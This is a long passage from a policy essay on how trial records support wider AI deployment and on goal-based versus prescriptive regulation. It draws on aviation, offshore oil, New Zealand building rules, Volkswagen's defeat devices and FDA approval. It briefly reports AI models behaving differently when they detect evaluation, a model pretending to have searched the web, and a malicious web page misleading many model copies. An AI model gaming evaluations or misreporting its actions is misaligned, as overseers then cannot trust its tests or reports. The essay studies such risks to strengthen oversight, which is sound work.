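A trial before a small step up in deployment raises an assessor's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent. It adds almost nothing before a hundredfold step, because the assessor must already be about 95 per cent sure that the system is perfect.

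The same record also supports a shorter period of future operation when a fleet is growing. With a prior confidence of 92 per cent, one clean year supports about five more years if the fleet stays the same size. It supports only about a year and a half if the fleet started from nothing and adds the same number of vehicles every month throughout.

In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period for which it can be 95 per cent confident of having no accidents then falls to about 10 months. If it adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the period never drops below about 15 months.

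Aircraft makers face the same problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that a new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights. Test flights cannot support a claim about the type's whole working life, but with good design evidence they can support a claim about the first six months with a few aircraft. Six months without a failure can then support a claim about the next six with a larger fleet.

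Prior evidence can greatly reduce the road testing that cars need, but it has to be very strong. Bishop and colleagues, citing work that includes *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), report that the requirement could fall from 275 million clean miles to 69 million if the assessor were already 90 per cent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target.

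### When the earlier evidence is wrong

In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives an example of how much a mistaken safety assessment can matter. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on no more than one flight in 10 million, but the other 10 per cent have an accident on one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model then faces a risk of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the assessment was wrong.

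A modest trial is very useful against this kind of mistake. An airliner that averages one accident per 100 flights has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without an accident. After 300 accident-free flights, the passenger's risk in this example falls to about one in 18,000.

Safety assessments have been badly wrong before. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Their 2022 paper gives the example of the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Frontier AI developers have hardly any record of safety cases that later experience confirmed or disproved, so an assessor has little basis for putting the chance of a serious mistake at 10 per cent or any other figure.

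### Where the assumptions fail for AI

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that people keep using it the same way, and that failures are independent. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions are realistic for a self-driving truck in a mine, but much less so for a consumer car that its manufacturer frequently upgrades. General-purpose AI models fit the assumptions even less well.

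Strictly, every update resets n, the number of cases observed, to zero. A service that handles 250 cases a month and gets a new model every month could never rule out failure rates below 1.2 per cent. Evidence from earlier versions still counts only if the developer shows that the update did not make the system less safe.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a new model should replace the old one. The developer compares the two models on separate slices of use and keeps the old one unless the new one is acceptable on every slice. The simulations used 512 examples per slice, with a target of releasing a harmful update no more than 5 per cent of the time. Such a test can detect a general decline in quality, but even 512 examples without a failure cannot rule out failure rates below about 0.6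 per cent.

Evidence from an old setting also has limited value in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a worked example for driverless vehicles, starting with 200 clean scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in safety only from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent, and further old evidence would add very little.

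Users also change what they do with a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but good results in one month are still weak evidence about the next.

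Assuming that runs fail independently is a poor assumption when failures come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore includes the chance that a run will fail if the previous one did. For AI the clusters could be very large, because all copies of a model share the same faults and one malicious web page could mislead thousands of them within an hour. An average of 30 failures per stage could mean 3,000 failures in one stage out of 100 and none in the rest. A small trial would probably miss such a fault.

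Attackers make the failure rate hard to define. If one phrase in a billion defeats a safeguard, a million ordinary requests will almost certainly not include it. But an attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time and post it online for others. Developers therefore have to test resistance to attack separately, because a trial without failures among ordinary users or trusted partners provides little evidence of it.

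A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so even a long trial without incidents may not predict its behavior in ordinary use.

### New statistics for AI releases

Williams and colleagues tried to get evidence of how a new model behaves in realistic use before anyone is exposed to it. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. Once the model was released, they compared the forecasts with real conversations.

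Most forecasts were fairly close, but the worst was 21 times too low. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It actually did so in 35.2 of every 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they may be able to fix.

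Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by at least half. Developers most need forecasts in those cases, but 11 is a small sample.

The researchers also searched about 700,000 replies from the released model for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. Under their assumptions, the search would reliably find only kinds that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. The 3/n formula gives a lower threshold, one in 233,000, because it assumes that reviewers recognise a misbehaviour from a single case, whereas the researchers required ten cases and allowed for several new kinds at once. If a model wrote 100 million replies a day, a misbehaviour just below the researchers' threshold could occur about 2,900 times a day without being found.

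*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic way to estimate this chance is to divide the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of uses. If 40 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 4 per cent. The paper's new method instead gives an upper limit on the chance. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

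Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed about 3,000 sessions to give even the weak assurance that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent. Using a cheaper AI judge for most of the labelling reduced the verified labels needed to about 900, but raised the number of sessions to nearly 9,000.

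The method counts every new kind of failure equally, whether it wastes a minute or deletes a company's records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

A developer can get around this by limiting the damage in advance. The refund agent, for example, is capped at £200 per claim and 1,000 claims a day. After 3,000 claims without a wrongful payment, the 3/n limit on the rate of wrongful payments is one in 1,000, so the expected loss is at most about £200 a day as long as the agent and the claims stay the same.

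## Whether goal-based and precautionary rules can hold back deployment

The table below compares nine rules and programmes on the seven parts of a full trial rule. "Number" means the text sets a figure, such as a deadline or a count of miles. "Goal" means the text describes the part in words and leaves someone to judge what is enough. "Both" means the text sets some figures and leaves the rest to judgement. Each row covers only the text it names, although a regulator may add more in a permit.

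| Rule or programme | Entry | Cap on use | Supervision | Evidence | Gate | Reporting | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Goal | Number | Goal | Goal | Absent | Goal | Goal |
| Utah's Doctronic agreement | Goal | Number | Number | Goal | Both | Goal | Goal |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal | Number | Goal |
| US federal review, Executive Order 14409 | Absent | Goal | Absent | Number, but classified | Absent | Absent | Absent |
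| California's SB 53, internal use | Goal | Absent | Goal | Goal | Goal | Number | Absent |
| IMO guidelines for ship trials, 2019 | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal | Absent | Goal | Goal |
| UN Regulation No. 185 for cars | Goal | Absent | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal |
| California's driverless permits | Both | Absent | Both | Goal | Both | Number | Goal |
| EU drone authorisations | Both | Absent | Goal | Goal | Absent | Goal | Goal |

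Most of the figures count time, miles or cases. Only the drone rules start from a published figure for acceptable harm, and none of the AI rules in the table includes a published limit on how often the system may be wrong. Four of the nine have no check that a system must pass before it moves from a trial to wider use.

### When a rule constrains a developer

A rule can hold back a deployment if it meets five conditions:

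- Somebody outside the developer can refuse.
- If the developer proves nothing, the answer is no.
- The person deciding can judge the proof, which takes access, expertise and a standard to compare it with.
- Officials can observe how the developer uses the system after they approve it.
- A developer that ignores a refusal loses more than it would by waiting.

A rule can meet all five without containing a number. A number mainly makes it easier to judge the proof and to check later use. If a company promises no more than one error per 1,000 and then measures three per 1,000, it can still launch unless someone has the power to stop it.

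The federal review of AI models fails the first condition because it gives no official the power to refuse deployment. Article 60 can fail the second because an authority's silence usually counts as approval. The 2019 ship guidelines meet the first two on paper, but a flag state with no software engineers would struggle to meet the third. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, so that case doesn't show that a rule can hold back deployment.

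California's driverless permits come closest to meeting all five conditions. The state suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 partly because the cars were not safe for public operation, which is a goal-based standard. Officials had trouble with the fourth condition, since they learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian.

### The case for goals

Fixed requirements become outdated as techniques improve. For several years, developers reduced harmful answers mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A rule written in 2023 might sensibly have required this method. A year later, as *From Principles to Rules* points out, research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might be more effective. A developer bound by the rule would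 have had to keep using the old method and would have had less reason to look for a better one.

Companies can also design a product to pass a known test, and one test rarely suits products as varied as the ships that the IMO guidelines cover.

A goal-based rule also makes the company that built the system responsible for finding its dangers. A company that follows a regulator's checklist has complied, even if the list omits a danger and someone is hurt. Under a duty to make the system safe, the same company would have broken the rule, which gives it a reason to look for dangers the regulator missed.

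### The case against goals

Vague duties are hard to enforce. An official who rejects a safety case has to explain why the remaining risk is unacceptable, usually to people who know the system much better. If the law does not define "acceptable", the company can appeal, and a cautious official may approve the deployment to avoid that.

Companies left to define acceptable risk for themselves do so inconsistently. Ziosi and colleagues found that some AI developers treat a dangerous capability as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards. The developers' frameworks often leave out a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model. In American aviation, by contrast, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company.

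A company writes a safety case to win approval, so its staff look for evidence that the system is safe. If none of them has thought of a danger, the safety case will omit it, and a thorough, well-written case may make an assessor less likely to look for it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases could create a false sense of safety, because engineers developed them for mature systems with well-understood hazards. A regulator could reduce this problem by paying a second team to argue that the system is dangerous, but that team would need the same access as the company's staff.

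### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* proposes that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and with specific rules where practice is already settled. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build expertise. As good practice emerged, more of the principles would become rules.

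The proposal rests on seven assumptions. Four are about knowledge: the risks are poorly understood and changing, many safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators lack expertise and information. The other three are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. According to the proposal, more rules may be better from the start if these assumptions are wrong.

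The assumption that companies may put profit before safety supports either principles or specific rules. Such a company might choose weak ways to meet a principle, or follow a rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. The proposal therefore needs close oversight, which American states have largely left out. California, for example, doesn't require any official to decide whether a developer's safety framework is good enough.

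The proposal also sets no date for turning principles into rules. In autonomous shipping, the "interim" guidelines of 2019 are still in force, which suggests that the change could take a long time.

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, a gas leak and explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. At the time, Britain regulated offshore safety mainly through detailed prescriptive rules. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, describes how these rules encouraged companies to comply with the text instead of assessing the risks of each workplace. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that every installation should have a safety case accepted by the regulator, and regulations made in 1992 put this into law.

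From 30 November 1995, it was an offence to operate a UK offshore installation without an accepted safety case, or to depart from one. Baily (1996), an official at the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE had by then assessed 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none.

The threat of refusal appears to have had an effect here, although a regulator that never refuses may be too weak to do so. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records that by the end of March 1995, officials had sent companies 13 notices of problems that they had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and 575 notices of problems that might prevent acceptance. The changes that followed included new equipment, more rigorous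 risk assessments and better fire protection for escape routes.

HSE accepted many safety cases because the companies promised improvements, so platforms kept operating before those improvements were finished. The compromise was understandable because most of the platforms were already producing oil when the law changed. The same compromise for AI would let a company run a model while still building the monitoring that its safety case relied on.

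HSE used 13 safety cases that had enough figures to estimate the effect on risk. The companies expected planned improvements to cut total deaths on these installations from four a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 per cent, most of it on three old platforms. This was a prediction from the companies' own documents, although Baily describes it as a reduction that had already happened. HSE also acknowledged other causes, including the shock of the disaster itself. In its survey of 21 companies, nine said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

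The best measurements are of oil and gas leaks, which can lead to explosions. Acheampong and colleagues found that leaks fell by 3.2 to 3.6 per cent a year between 1995 and 2011, or just over 40 per cent in total, after allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. The trend is no longer statistically significant when they add the oil price to the model. The study also has no figures from before the safety case regime, so it cannot show whether leaks fell faster than under the old rules.

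The regime cost the industry about £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or some £5 to £6 million for each of the 225 cases. It led to many documented repairs and gave Britain a regulator with a real power to refuse, but the evidence that the rules themselves reduced accidents is weaker.

Baily also warned that work offshore could easily drift away from the accepted safety case. Teams on land had usually written safety cases with the help of consultants, and platform workers found them hard to relate to their daily jobs. His inspectors had already used their legal powers to make a company share information about hazards as its safety case had promised. An AI company's work could drift from its safety case even faster, because engineers can change a model or its permissions in an afternoon.

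### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code that stated the results buildings had to achieve. Exterior walls, for example, had to keep out water that could damage the building. Builders could use new designs if these compared well with approved documents, tests and expert advice. Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry* traces the change to complaints about heavy regulation in the late 1970s and an official review that began in 1982.

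Over the next decade, builders put up thousands of homes whose walls let water in and trapped it, so the timber frames rotted. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected, according to Scoop's *Govt comes to the party 25% for leaky homes*. Owners had repaired just 3,500 when the government offered to pay a quarter of the cost. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a total liability of NZ$11.3 billion and notes that many people regard the crisis as a textbook example of how not to introduce performance-based rules. Later estimates of the number of homes were higher, and O'Sullivan, a former president of the country's institute of building surveyors, gives about 174,000 as of January 2022.

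Building Today, a trade magazine, defends the code on the grounds that "Not one leaky building complied" with it. This is probably true, but it is a weak defence. The code required walls to keep water out, so any wall that leaked broke it. But nobody could see the breach when the building was approved, and by the time the damage appeared, a family was living there.

Judging a design in advance was also difficult. According to Building Today, the official sample solution for exterior walls gave only minimal coverage of three types of cladding and nothing useful on windows. Designers were expected to work out the rest from the code's general statements. Council officials had little to compare a new cladding with when deciding whether it would keep water out for decades. New Zealand's councils were therefore outside bodies that could refuse a design, but they could not judge the evidence for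 it or observe how it performed in time.

An inquiry led by Don Hunn, a former head of the public service, criticised the light regulation. Laxon, who published extracts from Hunn's report in the New Zealand Herald, writes that the inquiry considered the Act a product of the free-market thinking of its time and in need of reassessment. Laxon, Dearnaley and Mold listed likely new controls, including registration for all builders, more inspections, more treated timber and a compulsory cavity inside the wall.

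The drainage cavity behind a wall's cladding is the most useful example for AI. It drains water that gets past the cladding, so it works even if the designer was wrong to argue that the cladding would keep water out. An inspector can check that the cavity is there before the wall is closed up. Sealing an AI test off from the internet similarly limits the damage if the safety case is wrong about how the model will behave.

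### How Volkswagen passed the emissions test

American emissions law set a numerical limit on the nitrogen oxides a diesel car could emit and required a laboratory test to check compliance. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test from signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road.

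Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and another 5 to 20 times. In September 2015, federal regulators accused the company of illegally selling about 482,000 such cars in the United States, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

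The limit was clear and anyone could repeat the test, but the prescriptive rule failed because the test conditions were so predictable that a car could detect them. AI models can create a similar problem even when the developer doesn't intend it, since some behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

The numerical limit still helped once researchers measured emissions on the road, because they could show how far the cars exceeded it instead of only suspecting that they were dirty. American law also had a more general rule banning "defeat devices", equipment that weakens emissions controls in normal driving, so Volkswagen could not argue that passing the laboratory test was enough.

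Volkswagen first blamed the high readings on technical problems. It admitted the deception after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation. The power to refuse approval therefore got the truth from a company that had cheated the test for six years. Europe later added a road test with portable equipment, which first applied to new types of car in September 2017.

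### The price of precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. If a regulator delays a new medicine until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die of the disease it treats in the meantime. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both approving the medicine and delaying it. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

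This objection is strong against open-ended delay but weaker against a short trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that a medical AI would prevent 10 serious harms a month if it worked, but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would harm 1,000 people before anyone stopped it. Each month of delay then leads to 9.5 expected harms that the AI would have prevented. A one-month trial that would catch the fault four times out of five prevents 40 expected harms, so it is well worth the delay. If the same trial took six months, the delay would lead to 57 expected harms and the trial would no longer be worthwhile.

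Sometimes nobody can supply such figures. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that precaution should govern a narrower set of decisions. In these, people have no reliable probabilities, could accept the outcome of the cautious choice, would gain little they care about by doing better, and realistically could face a disaster they could not accept if they chose the alternative. Sunstein himself came to support special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, as long as officials also count what the precautions cost.

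Under these narrower versions, deploying an agent that handles refunds requires only ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because staff can pay back a customer. Publishing the weights of a model that can hack into power stations is a much better candidate for precaution, because nobody can recall the copies.

People will still disagree about which disasters are realistic. Drawing on Sunstein, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn in *An FDA for AI?* that officials should not choose the strictest response just because someone can imagine the end of the world, and should also consider how people would respond to the danger. But Carpenter and Ezell also recognise that a government that starts with light rules and learns from accidents may not be able to recover from the worst one.

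The narrower principle helps less when both going ahead and waiting could lead to disaster. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that if a careful company delays, less careful rivals could end up with the strongest models. If that is correct, waiting also carries a catastrophic risk. A rule for all developers answers much of this argument, but it cannot bind companies in countries that do not adopt it.

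### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

Several people have proposed regulating frontier AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. A company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may move to the next stage. Early trials of a drug in people mainly test for toxicity, and later ones test safety and benefit in patients. The company then applies for permission to sell the drug.

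The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Officials can insist on well-run trials because a company with bad data will not get approval. The company usually does more testing than it would choose to, because the regulator's standard of proof is likely to be higher than its own. It also has a reason to be honest, since most of its future profit depends on products that the same officials have yet to approve. This incentive would be strong for an AI developer that finishes a new model every few weeks, but the regulator would have to review eight or ten models a year from one company.

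Carpenter and Ezell set out what the system assumes about the product and the industry, and where frontier AI differs.

| Assumption | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can define the product | A molecule stays the same | Further training or new tools can change a model's risks |
| Officials know whom to regulate | One company sponsors each application | Developers and the companies that build on their models can both change the risks |
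| Tests measure the main dangers | Researchers know the signs and frequency of liver damage | Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined |
| Officials can see the testing | Companies register their trials, and outside scientists take part | Records are patchy, and companies have reasons to withhold them |
| Officials can detect unapproved products | Insurers and doctors help to keep them out of use | Large training runs may be detectable from their use of computing power, but smaller changes may not be |

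Drugs and AI models also differ in the harm they can do before approval. A rejected drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but Carpenter and Ezell noted that someone might steal an unreleased AI model. Approval before sale would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

Carpenter and Ezell regard weak enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to approval, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. The FDA's system took decades to develop. The 1906 food and drugs law let the government remove products already on sale, Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962.

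Approval already looks more practical for narrow uses of AI. An AI that renews prescriptions has a defined group of patients and a known list of things that can go wrong. A regulator could therefore approve a particular use of a model and require a new application for each additional use. This would cover many of the systems that make decisions about ordinary people, but it would not address a general model's ability to help hackers.

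Even the FDA is much weaker after approval than before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted eight more studies for review, leaving 60 per cent outstanding. A company has much less reason to finish a study once its product is on sale.

### Figures that AI rules could include now

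*From Principles to Rules* argues that some requirements for frontier AI are already specific enough to be rules, such as the categories of information that developers must report about their models. It suggests that rules on access for outside researchers and evaluators could also be fairly specific. It proposes keeping the duty to prevent misuse general because the best methods keep changing, but standards bodies could set a level of resistance to jailbreaks and let developers choose how to reach it.

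Regulators could add several other figures to goal-based rules without first settling how safe a model must be. The specific values below are invented.

- A limit on growth. A service that completes a stage without a serious failure could at most double its total use in the next one, since a clean record gives little support for a much larger step.
- A pass mark set in advance. The developer would propose its own measure and threshold, the regulator would approve them before the trial, and the developer would report every attempt, including failed ones.
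- A tested stop. Before each training run or live trial, staff would trigger the shutdown and record that it worked within 60 seconds.
- Notice to victims. A developer whose system enters someone else's network would tell the owner within 24 hours of finding out.
- Checks in live use. The regulator would choose 1 per cent of real decisions for outside review, without telling the developer which ones.
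- An end date for promises. If a regulator approves a system on condition that the developer finishes some work by 1 June, the approval would lapse on that day unless the work is done.

The last two measures respond most directly to the record. Volkswagen's software could detect a laboratory test, but a system that cannot detect which decisions an outsider will review has to perform well on all of them. An approval that expires would have given drug companies a reason to finish their studies, and would make it less risky for a regulator to accept a safety case with work outstanding.

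Some of this needs no new legislation. The European Commission still has to specify the detailed elements of an Article 60 testing plan, and it could require each plan to state a maximum number of participants and a pass mark. National authorities would then have specific terms to approve or reject. Utah could include a pass mark and an automatic return to full review in any extension of Doctronic's agreement, as it has already done for Nolla Health. In the United States, however, a limit on the growth of frontier models would need a new law, because no agency has a clear power to enforce such a limit.

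A numerical limit on catastrophic risk would be harder to use, because no current test could show that a frontier model meets it. A regulator could still set one, as aviation authorities do, so that every developer had to argue for the same level of safety in its safety case. The regulator could then compare the cases against a common standard and reject the weakest, if it had the legal power to do so.
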